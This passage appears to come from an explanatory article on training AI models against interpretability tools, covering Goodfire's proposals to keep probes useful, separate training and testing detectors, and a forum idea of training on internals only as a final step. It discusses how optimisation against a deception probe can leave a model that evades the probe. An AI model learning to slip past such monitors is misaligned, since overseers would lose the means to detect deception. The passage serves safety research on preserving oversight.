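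In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, chief scientist Thomas McGrath accepts that naively training a model to lower a probe's score makes the probe useless. He wants to separate the things a model would learn from a dataset and choose which to keep, rather than oppose what it learns. For example, if a model would learn both arithmetic and a pirate accent from sums written in pirate-speak, developers could keep only the arithmetic. The forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* acknowledges that this differs from penalising bad thoughts but leaves open whether the difference is enough to protect interpretability tools.

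McGrath responds to the test-set argument by proposing that developers use some tools for training and others for testing. Training needs methods that take little compute, because they run constantly. Developers have to test a finished model thoroughly only once, so they can use slower methods, such as networks trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He admits that the proposal is untested, and that tools based on the same assumptions about how models store information could fail together. Using one linear probe for training and another for testing would therefore offer little independence, particularly if both were trained on the same labels.

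The hallucination experiment had a different kind of independent check, because Gemini could search the web whether or not the probes still worked. A developer training against deception might have no such check, so it would lose more by training on the best available detector.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, another forum post, proposes a compromise in which developers could train on internals, but only as the last step, and would run their safety evaluations on the model from before that step. They would trust the new model no more than the old one, even if it behaved better, and would keep the old one publicly available. This preserves the evaluation of the old model, but that evaluation can't detect problems that the final step introduces.
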